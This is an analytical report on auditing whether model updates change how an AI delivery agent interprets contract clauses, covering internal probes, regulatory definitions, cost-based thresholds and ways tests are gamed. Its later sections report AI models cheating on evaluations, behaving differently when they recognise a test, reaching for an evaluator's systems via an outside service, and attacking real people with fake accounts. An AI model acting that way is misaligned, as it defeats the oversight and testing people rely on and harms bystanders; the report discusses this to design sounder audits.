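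The closest internal counterpart of a change in how a model reads a commitment is a feature that becomes active on different cases. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a simple way to track this with a fixed dictionary of features, which is to measure the change in a feature's average strength over a set of examples, and the share of examples on which it is active. Suppose a feature for "material" has a strength of 1 whenever it is active, and after the update it is no longer active for delays of two to five days. Over delays of one to ten days, both figures fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Both are averages, so the auditor should also check which individual cases changed.

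### Directions that used to be silent

Pandey (2025), in *Zero-Direction Probing*, proposes monitoring directions in which the baseline's activations are always zero. If the second number in every activation is twice the first, for example, then twice the first minus the second is always zero. Any activity in such a direction, v, must come from the update:

leak = Σ (a(new, x) · v)²

The sum runs over the texts and over the silent directions, if there are several. The paper is purely theoretical. It assumes that the auditor can identify the silent directions from a sample of activations and that the update changes those activations by at most a fixed fraction, such as a tenth. The alarm thresholds also assume normally distributed activations. A version for continuous monitoring requires a clear gap between silent and active directions, well-behaved noise and steps that shrink over time. Another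 theorem assumes that the silent directions have no effect on the baseline's output.

One of Pandey's main claims is that any leak means the update has changed the activations in every direction, but the proof establishes only that it has changed them in at least one. The alarm threshold is also loose. If 100 of 4,000 directions are silent, the alarm is triggered only when they account for more than 2.5% of all activity, whereas an unchanged model would show no activity in them. The method would also miss both of the earlier examples in which the agent stopped reporting short delays, since neither involves a silent direction. If experiments support it, the method might work as a low-compute check for whether a model has changed at all.

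### Which internal changes call for a behavioural test

The supplier should rerun its delivery cases if the old probe, after alignment, places borderline delays on the other side of its cut-off, if a feature for "material" becomes active on different cases, or if three-day delays move away from ten-day delays and towards trivial ones. Any of these changes warrants a rerun only if it exceeds the change in the control copy. If alignment fails but retraining succeeds, that is also worth following up with cases that vary the cargo's value and the route as well as the length of the delay. An alarm from a trait monitor calls for a broader test, because it could indicate reluctance to send bad news instead of a different interpretation of the clause.

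A reading has changed only if r has. A large cosine distance, a low CKA on general text, activity in a silent direction, or the failure of an old probe that works again after alignment doesn't establish such a change by itself. These results suggest that the supplier should recalibrate its internal monitors, and they may justify running a routine test early. More specific warning signs only suggest which cases to try. If the answers to those cases are the same, the supplier should repeat them with reasoning off before dismissing the warning.

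The supplier should still test the agent's behaviour on the delivery cases after every update, even when the probe shows no movement, because the change may be in later layers, the system prompt or the surrounding software.

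## Where to set the threshold for a major update

A regression test on the delivery clause measures how much the agent's behavior has changed, such as a 4-point fall in the share of late shipments it reports. The supplier and the factory should agree in advance how large a change must be before they treat an update as major and review terms they had already settled. They also need an easier check to decide when to run the test, because a provider can change its model often and without notice.

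### Four possible triggers

The size of the intervention is the easiest trigger to write into a rule. Before anyone runs the new version, the developer knows how much computing power and data the intervention used, and those figures are hard to dispute. This trigger works best for very large changes, since months of extra training will probably give a model abilities that nobody tested in the old one.

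Small amounts of training can also change behaviour a lot. Kaplan's 6,000 harmful medical answers moved a Qwen model's self-interest score by 43 points with reasoning off. If those answers averaged 500 tokens and the model's original training used ten trillion, the fine-tuning added 0.00003% to the training data. The apparent purpose of the training is an unreliable guide to how behaviour will change. Richter and colleagues compared five copies of Llama 3, each fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, with a copy tuned to refuse fewer requests. The most toxic of the six was an ordinary copy, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. A supplier can also change a model's behaviour without training, by rewriting its system prompt.

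A large update can also leave the model's interpretation of a clause unchanged. If the contract requires a notice "within four hours" of the carrier's message, a model trained from scratch will probably read the deadline the same way its predecessor did. The two OpenAI models that Wu and Xiao tested, for example, nearly always followed a redefined term when they could see the definition.

A provider's version label is easy to check, and both firms can see it if the supplier passes it on. It works best when the provider dates its versions, announces each new one and keeps the old one running for a while, so that the firms know when to test and can compare the two. But in Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, gpt-5-chat-latest went from mostly harmful to mostly helpful behaviour without a change of name, and Facchini found differences in a dated version of GPT-4.1. The label also stays the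 same when the supplier's own software stops loading the annex with the definitions.

Internal measurements can reveal effects of an update that don't yet show in the agent's answers, as they did when Kaplan's Qwen model reasoned before answering. But training on correct medical advice moved the power-seeking measurement even further without making the answers more self-interested. The firms would also struggle to choose a limit, because nobody knows how many missed notices correspond to a 10-degree rotation in a model's activations. Nor could the factory check the measurement.

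A change in verdicts under the clause is closest to what the factory cares about, and the firms can put a price on it. This trigger works best for a clause that the agent applies often, to situations the firms can describe in advance. It misses changes outside the test cases, as with the version that reads "by the end of the day" in a different time zone. It would also miss an agent that still calls a three-day delay material but no longer reports it.

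The firms can combine these triggers. A new label, a round of training, an edited prompt or an internal alarm would each require the supplier to run the delivery cases, and the results would determine whether the update was major. If a trigger turned out to be a false alarm, the only consequence would be an extra test.

### How existing rules define a modified model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, but it doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) proposes counting the company as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model that poses what the Act calls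 systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

The European Commission expects a modification of this size to significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing power. Few companies will reach the threshold, and the Commission's *General FAQ* notes that most fine-tuning falls below it. The FAQ adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

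The one-third criterion applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. When the original provider develops its own model further, the European Commission treats every version from the start of the main training run onwards as the same model. The provider must keep its documentation current and continue to assess any systemic risk. If a supplier rents the model, its agent's behaviour could therefore change completely while the model legally remains the same. This definition is reasonable for rules that decide who must document a model, respect copyright and manage systemic risk, but it would be a poor one for a supply contract.

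Unlike the Commission, California does not use a number to define a major update. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of a 2025 law called SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. If they make a material change to that framework, they have 30 days to publish the new text and justify the change. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) present the law as a way to increase transparency about catastrophic risk.

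New York followed California by amending its own law on these models, the RAISE Act, to require such a report, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as introduced in January 2026, repeats the phrase "substantially modified" without defining it and has large developers explain in their frameworks how they apply it. A developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. The bill targets incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so an agent that stops reporting three-day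 delays is far outside its purpose.

A criterion that a developer sets for itself is also a written commitment, and people can disagree about how to read it. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Part of the dispute was over what a criterion in OpenAI's own safety framework meant. OpenAI cited proxy tests and the judgement of its internal experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure a model's long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the criterion didn't look ambiguous.

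OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It ties retesting to OpenAI's reasons for judging a model's risks acceptable. OpenAI records those reasons and the foreseeable conditions that would undermine the judgement. For models that the EU's Act covers, it updates its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" those reasons. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated version.

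All of this is meant to control severe risks to the public, and "materially" is as open to interpretation as "material change" is in the delivery contract. But the supplier and the factory could use the same structure. When they sign, they could list the facts they are relying on: the agent loads the annex, it runs at a stated reasoning setting, and it reports a three-day delay. A change in any of these facts would require a new test. Under a similar European Commission rule, a provider that has persuaded the Commission that a model poses no systemic risk must notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

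The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices that use AI get future changes authorised in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the modifications it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission if it follows the plan. A supply contract could adapt this idea by letting the supplier change the style of its notices or move to a newer model if the agent passes the agreed delivery cases. Any other change would need the factory's consent.

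### Naming a model in the contract

Arbel and Hoffman propose that contracts include "choice of model" clauses, which specify the model a court should consult when the contract is silent or ambiguous. Their sample clause names a model and a version "or any successor", and refers to a protocol for querying it. The clause doesn't determine which model runs a party's agent, but the provider may replace either model before the contract ends.

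Arbel and Hoffman argue that a bare model name should include later versions. Contracts often refer to outside texts that change, such as an industry's trading rules, and by default an undated reference usually includes later revisions, particularly if the parties knew revisions would come. They cite a 2006 case between Constellation Power Source and Select Energy, in which a federal court in Connecticut took this view, partly because the contract used broad, unqualified wording. Anyone who names an AI model can expect the provider to replace it, so by the same reasoning the name would include its successors. Parties who want only the version available at signing would have to say so explicitly.

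This default is open to dispute. Arbel and Hoffman also cite a drafting manual in which Kenneth Adams interprets a reference as meaning the version in force at signing, unless the contract adds words such as "as in effect at any given time". Two firms that name a model without a version therefore cannot be sure which view a court will take. Tying a reference to one version is fairly common elsewhere. For example, some class-action settlements tie diagnostic terms to a particular edition of the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders.

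Accepting every successor model in advance is a bigger concession than accepting revised trading rules, because a firm can compare the old and new texts of the rules but can learn how a new model interprets "material change" only by testing it. The supplier and the factory could limit this concession by accepting a successor only if its verdicts on the worked cases stay within the agreed tolerance.

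Arbel and Hoffman expect firms to run a draft contract through the named model before they sign, to see how it would resolve the gaps. They suggest courts could later examine what the model predicted and whether the parties discussed it. For the delivery clause, the model's answers would also show how it interpreted the clause at the time. If the supplier runs the agent on a different model, the agent's own interpretation needs a separate record.

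### Pinned versions and their retirement

A supplier can pin its agent to an exact model version, usually by requesting the model under a dated name. The provider then cannot move the agent to a successor automatically, so the supplier chooses when to switch. Until it switches, the agent misses improvements, such as a newer model's greater skill at finding the right date in a series of amendments.

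Pinned versions don't last indefinitely, as Facchini found, and a three-year supply contract could easily outlast the version it names. A supplier that runs a model with published weights can keep its own copy, but must then maintain the hardware and serving software.

The contract should therefore cover what happens when the provider retires the old version of the model. It could require the supplier to tell the factory as soon as the provider announces a date, run both versions on the delivery cases while the old one is still available, and adopt the new one if the change is within the limit. Otherwise, a person could decide the borderline shipments until the firms have reviewed the clause.

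This plan fails if the old version disappears without notice, so the supplier should collect the baseline's answers when the firms sign. The firms can preserve those answers more reliably than they can preserve a model, although the answers cover only the cases the firms thought to include.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

A threshold for the delivery clause should depend on what a changed reading costs. Suppose the agent applies the clause 500 times a year, each misreading costs the factory €40 in idle staff and rebooked lorries, and a review of the clause costs €1,000. If an update changes a share s of the agent's decisions, and each changed decision is a misreading, the yearly loss is 500 × s × €40. A review that restores the old reading pays for itself once that loss exceeds its own cost:

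s > cost of review / (uses per year × cost of a misreading) = 1,000 / (500 × 40) = 5%

If the agent misreads the clause 5% of the time, it does so 25 times a year and the factory loses €1,000. At 10%, the factory loses €2,000, so a review saves €1,000 over the year.

The formula uses the share of real decisions that change, which can be very different from the share of test cases that change. A good test has many borderline cases because those reveal the most. Suppose they make up 80% of the test but only 10% of real shipments, and the new version changes its verdict on 40% of them and on no other cases. Then 32% of the test verdicts change but only 4% of real decisions do, and the yearly loss is €800. The firms should weight each kind of case by how often it occurs in their shipping records before they apply the limit.

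They should also count changes in each direction separately, because a missing notice usually costs more than an unnecessary one. Suppose an update drops notices in 10% of decisions and adds them in another 10%, and reading an unnecessary notice costs the factory €2. The average change is zero, but the yearly loss is 500 × (0.10 × 40 + 0.10 × 2), or €2,100. That is more than twice the cost of a review.

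The threshold rises to 6.25% if a review has only an 80% chance of restoring the old reading. It rises to 20% if the firms expect another update in three months and count only the 125 decisions before then. But the next version may well keep the changed reading if it is a further-trained copy, so a full year is the safer assumption unless the firms know that the provider will reverse the change.

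The same reasoning applies to deciding when to run a test. Suppose a test costs €100, and catching an update that changes 10% of decisions saves €1,000 after the cost of the review. Testing every update is then worthwhile if more than one in ten changes that many decisions. If such updates are rarer, the supplier could wait for a cheap signal, such as a new label or an alarm from a monitor, before testing.

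Richter and colleagues instead set the tolerance by measuring how much the old version varies under changes that everyone considers harmless. In a translation experiment, they used the difference between Llama 3 with plain prompts and Llama 3 with examples added to the prompt. The examples raised its average score from 0.168 to 0.177. When they replaced Llama 3 with Aya-23, a multilingual model that scored 0.297, the test detected the change in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples.

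The choice of tolerance can decide whether a model is flagged. In one toxicity experiment, the test flagged all five copies fine-tuned on ordinary tasks every time at the strictest setting, but consistently flagged none at high tolerances.

The firms need to compare a change with harmless variation to tell whether it is unusual, and use the cost calculation to tell whether it is expensive. If rewording the carrier's messages already changes 3% of the old version's decisions, a 5% limit is workable, but a 1% limit would trigger constant alarms. The firms would do better to make the clause more precise than to set the limit that low.

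### Different limits for different clauses

A single limit for the whole contract would suit few of its clauses. The figures below are invented, but they show how widely the break-even point can vary when every review costs €1,000:

| Clause | Uses per year | Cost of a misreading | Break-even change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge orders "promptly" | 10,000 | €0.20 | 50% |
| Report a "material change" in delivery | 500 | €40 | 5% |
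| Report "suspected contamination" | 10 | €20,000 | 0.5% |

The acknowledgement clause hardly needs monitoring. Even if an agent started treating four hours as prompt instead of two, the added delay would do too little harm to justify a review.

The limit for the contamination clause is too small for the firms to enforce by testing. A change of 0.5% means one misreading in 20 years, and detecting it reliably would take more than 38,000 test cases, assuming the same variability as for the delivery cases. The firms could instead have a person review how the agent handles the clause after every known update, or replace "suspected contamination" with a list of laboratory results that always require a report. They could also have the agent forward every doubtful case to a person, so that its own reading would matter less.

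How often to test a clause depends on its wording as well as its cost. Open-ended terms and unusual definitions justify more frequent tests than a numerical deadline does, even when the limit is the same.

### Who should have to prove what

Tests are imprecise, so the outcome often depends on which firm has to prove its case. Suppose the limit is 5 points and a test measures a change of 3 points, with a margin of error of 3 points either way. If the supplier must show that the change is below 5, it can't, because the true figure could be 6, so the firms review the clause. If the factory must show that the change is above 5, it can't do that either, so there is no review.

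There is a good argument for placing the burden of proof on the supplier, which chooses the model, holds the old version or its recorded answers, and knows its own prompts. The factory sees only the notices it receives. The burden also gives the supplier a reason to run enough cases, since a larger test narrows the margin of error. If the factory had to prove the change, a small and uninformative test would favour the supplier. The European Commission follows a similar principle for systemic risk. Once a model exceeds the computing threshold, its provider has to supply the evidence that the model lacks the capabilities the law presumes.

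The supplier could object that it doesn't control the provider's updates and may not learn of them before the factory does. A small firm might also find it expensive to prove stability for every clause after every update. Both objections have some merit, but the factory has even less control and less information. The contract could require the supplier to prove stability only for clauses where a misreading is expensive, and require the factory to prove a change in the rest. It could also let the factory demand an extra review if the factory pays for it.

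The factory loses €40 for each misreading. If the supplier pays for the review but bears none of these losses, the supplier saves money by never finding a change. The firms should therefore set the limit using their combined costs and make the supplier pay for a review whenever its test can't rule out a change above that limit.

Whichever firm carries the burden, the other needs enough information to repeat the test. For court cases, Arbel and Hoffman would require anyone who relies on a model's output to disclose the model, version, prompt, system instructions, run settings and any tools the model could use. The other side could then run its own query. The supplier could give the factory the same details and the agent's replies with each test report. It could withhold commercially sensitive parts of its system prompt if an independent tester can see them.

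### Small updates that add up

Limiting the change in each update doesn't limit the total change. Suppose ten successive updates each make the agent drop notices in another 2% of decisions. Each update passes a 5-point limit because the supplier compares it with the previous version. By the tenth update, the agent's interpretation has moved 20 points from the one the firms had in mind when they signed.

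One update of 2 points costs the factory €400 a year, which doesn't justify a €1,000 review, but all ten updates together cost €4,000 a year. Comparing each update with the baseline would have triggered a review at the third, when the total change reached 6 points and the yearly loss reached €1,200.

Real updates won't always move the reading in the same direction. If each of the ten were equally likely to move it 2 points up or down, the typical distance from the baseline would be about 2 × √10, or 6.3 points, which is far less than 20 but still over the limit. Comparing each version with the previous one is also a poor way to detect the trend, since a test that can reliably detect a change of 5 points will usually miss a change of 2. A supplier could also deliberately split a large update into smaller ones to stay under the limit.

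Existing rules handle the accumulation of small changes in different ways. New York's bill adds the computing power used for later fine-tuning to that of the original training run when determining whether a model is large enough to be covered. OpenAI considers a six-monthly update to its safety report unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update, so small changes should count together until the report is next revised, even if none is material by itself.

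The supplier and the factory should likewise measure every version against the last reading they both approved, using the stored answers if the old model no longer runs. They could add a yearly check regardless of triggers, in case the provider's changes were too small or too quiet to set one off. If they accept a new reading after a review, they should record it as an amendment, with fresh verdicts on the worked cases, and measure later versions against it. Passing the test shouldn't make an update the new baseline, because the next update could then move the reading by another 5 points.

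## How the measurements can be gamed, and what makes that harder

Safeguards have to keep both the supplier and the factory from gaming a test, because both have money at stake in its result. A false finding of "no change" saves the supplier the €1,000 review and lets it keep a model it may prefer for its price, while the factory keeps paying for missed notices. A false finding of "change" gives whichever firm regrets the contract a reason to reopen it. The factory might want to do so after the market price of parts falls, and the supplier after it rises.

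### Training on the test cases

A supplier that knows the 50 delivery cases can fine-tune its agent on the baseline's answers to them. The agent will then pass the test no matter how it handles real shipments. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of familiarity raises scores, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

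The remedy is to keep some cases private. If an update has changed the agent's reading of a share p of cases, and a tester draws n unseen cases at random, then:

chance of drawing at least one changed case = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 5% of cases changed and 60 private cases, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

The tester has to draw the cases independently, from the same range of situations in which 5% have changed. Sixty paraphrases of one delay would count as a single case. The calculation also assumes that nobody has trained the agent on the cases, that the agent treats them like real shipments, and that every changed case produces a visibly different verdict. If a changed case does so only 80% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one different verdict falls to 91%. If the update changed only 1% of cases, 60 private cases will include a changed one just 45% of the time, and the tester would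 need about 300 to reach 95%.

A single different verdict doesn't prove that the agent's interpretation has changed. If two runs of the old version differ on any given case 3% of the time, they will differ on at least one of the 60 cases about 84% of the time. When the old and new versions differ on a case, the tester should rerun it several times on each.

Private cases should include tasks as well as questions. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which extra safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A delivery agent could likewise learn to say that a three-day delay is material without learning to send the notice.

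A test case also stops being private once the supplier's system has processed it, because the supplier can read its own logs. The tester therefore needs enough cases to use new ones for each test.

### Choosing what to compare

The supplier can choose a baseline or test setting that makes drift look smaller. For example, it can compare the new version with last month's instead of the one in use at signing, or test at a reasoning level that hides drift. To prevent this, the firms can agree on the baseline answers and settings when they sign. Each can keep a copy of the answers with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

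A more serious problem is that the tested agent may not be the one that handles shipments. In 2025 Meta entered Chatbot Arena with a version of its Llama 4 model that it had optimised for the site. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, Meta acknowledged this after users complained, and the ordinary version then scored much lower. A mismatch can also happen without any attempt to mislead. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, which evaluates AI models, tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. The tester should therefore reach the supplier's agent through the same channel as the factory's real messages.

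The supplier can also avoid a test by splitting or relabelling an update. Comparing every version with the original baseline deals with splitting. Relabelling is harder to prevent, because the supplier might describe a new model as a "configuration change" that the contract doesn't cover. Product names are also a poor guide to the underlying model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for instance, are the same model with different safeguards. The contract can therefore require tests on random dates as well as at the agreed triggers, so that testing doesn't depend only on what the supplier calls an update. Some of these random tests will be run on an agent that hasn't changed, which wastes money but also supplies a null test.

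### Reporting only the best result

Suppose an update has cut the agent's notices by 10 percentage points, and the contract allows a measured drop of up to 5 points. A test on 50 cases has a standard error of about 5 points, so it will show a drop of less than 5 points about 16% of the time. If the supplier runs ten tests on different cases and reports only the best, the chance of passing rises to about 82%. Conversely, the factory can keep testing until random variation raises an alarm.

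The 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena was largely about this practice. Singh and colleagues examined records of two million comparisons and found that the site had let a few companies test many models privately and publish only the scores they chose. Meta had 27 private variants on the site before the release of Llama 4, and Google had 10. The researchers had a stake in the dispute, since several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

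*The Leaderboard Illusion* also describes submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes the best of several scores. If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. The higher of two scores for the same model will then exceed its true score by about 6 points on average, and the highest of 27 by about 20. Real variants also differ in quality, which increases the advantage. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because the paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

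LMArena also replied that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that larger companies submitted more because they developed more. But an equal right to submit doesn't remove the bias if only some companies have many variants to choose from.

LMArena, now called Arena, has since tightened some of its rules. In September 2025, it began publishing a log of changes to its ranking method. Its policy, updated in April 2026, requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it submits before release is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ, or if the company doesn't release it within two weeks of the score's publication. These rules address what Meta did with Llama 4. But a written confirmation doesn't show how many other variants a company tried first. To address this, Singh and colleagues proposed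 publishing every score permanently and limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

Leaving out a few results can matter as much as leaving out whole tests. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes an analysis by researchers at MIT and IBM in which removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. A supplier that may discard "invalid" runs after seeing the answers can change a close result in the same way. The firms should write the rules for excluding runs before the test begins.

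The supplier should commit to a version before the tester draws the cases, and only that run should count. This is better than requiring the supplier to disclose every test, which is hard to enforce because the supplier can run tests on its own machines. If an unexpected pattern appears in the results, the tester can use new cases to check whether it is real. After a preliminary run showed the clearest shifts in two of seven dispositions, Kaplan wrote new questions for those two and reported only the new results.

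### Asking for too little data

A supplier can also offer a test so small that it will probably miss a change. If an update has changed 5% of cases, a test of ten random cases has a 60% chance of including none of them. The supplier may have legitimate reasons for a small test, such as cost or keeping its customers' data confidential.

If the contract requires an equivalence bound instead of a number of cases, the supplier gains nothing by running a small test. Ten cases in perfect agreement would not be enough, because they can't rule out a change above the bound. The factory could abuse this rule by demanding a bound so tight that no affordable test would satisfy it. The firms should work out how many cases a bound requires before they agree to it.

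### Optimising for a test without meaning to cheat

A result can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Suppose the supplier's engineers see that the agent failed three port-change cases and rewrite its prompt until it passes them. This is normal engineering and may improve how the agent handles real port changes, but the three cases are now poor evidence of how it handles others. Singh and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They also acknowledge that companies often finish development with several candidate models and have to choose one somehow.

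If an agent's agreement with the baseline rises from 80% to 98% on the known cases but stays at 80% on private ones, the supplier has fitted the agent to the test, intentionally or not. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as hidden test runs or software that sends the tester's messages to a different model. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) cites Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and switch to a low-emission mode. A contract could treat such concealment as a breach and require only a new test on fresh cases for ordinary overfitting.

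The agent may also game a test without the supplier's knowledge. In a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a configuration error made the task impossible. AISI reports that the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's evaluation systems.

### When the agent recognises a test

Tests are weaker evidence of how an agent will behave at work when the model recognises that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal readings connected awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% with Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

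Models from several developers show signs of evaluation awareness, so a supplier can't avoid the problem by changing provider. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) describes similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Monitoring the agent at work may not catch what the tests miss, because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

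A constant effect would do little harm to a comparison of versions. Let the test gap be the agent's rate of notices in tests minus its rate in real use. Then:

measured change = change in real use + (new test gap − old test gap)

If the gap between an agent's behaviour in tests and at work is the same for both versions, it doesn't affect the measured change. Suppose, though, that the old version reports 80% of three-day delays both in tests and at work. The new version reports only 60% at work, but it recognises the test and reports 80% there. Reporting at work has fallen by 20 percentage points, yet the test shows no change and the supplier passes. An update that makes an agent better at recognising tests can therefore hide a change in its conduct or make the test show one that didn't happen.

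### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they recognize a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

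Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their results, but telling them what the evaluation measured did. A wrong description moved their results in the opposite direction from a correct one. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because some mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases were matched only approximately to real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test retained some value for comparing models.

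The delivery agent could make the same kind of mistake. If it takes a simulated carrier message for a test of whether it can spot fraud, it may ignore the new arrival date, even though it would have relayed a date from a real message.

In another experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. Adding a sentence that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The sentence therefore widened the difference between the two versions from 23 points to 46. The main comparison used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they show how an update could alter the test gap.

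Other findings are mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that reducing models' awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. Kaplan also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A test result therefore isn't necessarily wrong just because models often recognise the test.

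In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

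Good behaviour in a recognisable test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. If the delivery agent hides a delay in a test, the supplier shouldn't dismiss the result just because the agent guessed that the factory wasn't real.

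### Testing with real work

The most direct remedy is to make the test resemble the agent's normal work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. The model showed signs of thinking it was being tested about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a test made of difficult prompts.

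The method's worst error was predicting that GPT-5.4 would cheat in a particular way with its calculator tool 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, when the true figure was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. OpenAI warns that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can also reveal to the model that it is being tested.

The supplier and the factory could use their own shipping records to replay carrier messages from past months through the new version. They would have to reproduce the order system and mailbox as they were at the time, because an agent that can see today's date, for instance, might notice that a delivery "due next week" was due in March.

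### What the safeguards cost

An independent tester reduces the supplier's control over test cases and results, but needs money and access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that fast releases and rising computing costs are putting pressure on the people who evaluate leading models. If a tester charged €1,000 per update, checking ten updates a year would cost ten times the yearly loss from a 5% change in the delivery clause. The firms could instead have the tester check a few updates chosen at random, without telling the supplier in advance which ones.

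Testers can also depend on the companies they test. Arena sells evaluation services to AI developers while ranking their models, and UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that its annualised revenue was $100 million in June 2026. This gives Arena a reason to keep those customers, though it doesn't show that Arena favours them. Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access, because they can read a model's reasoning only if the developer agrees (Apollo Research, 2026). The two firms could share the tester's fee and write the tester's right of access into the contract. They should also keep the agent from helping to prepare its own test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, developers used both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug their own evaluation systems.

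A preserved baseline version lets the tester run new cases on the old and new models side by side. With published weights, this requires only storage and occasional computing time. Once a provider retires a rented version, only its recorded answers remain, so the tester can no longer run it on the fresh cases the tests need. The tester could instead write 600 cases at signing, record the baseline's answers, keep the set sealed and use 60 cases in each of ten tests. The supplier's logs could still expose the cases during the first recording, so the tester should run the baseline on its own account if possible. Cases written at signing may also become outdated as the firms add routes and products.

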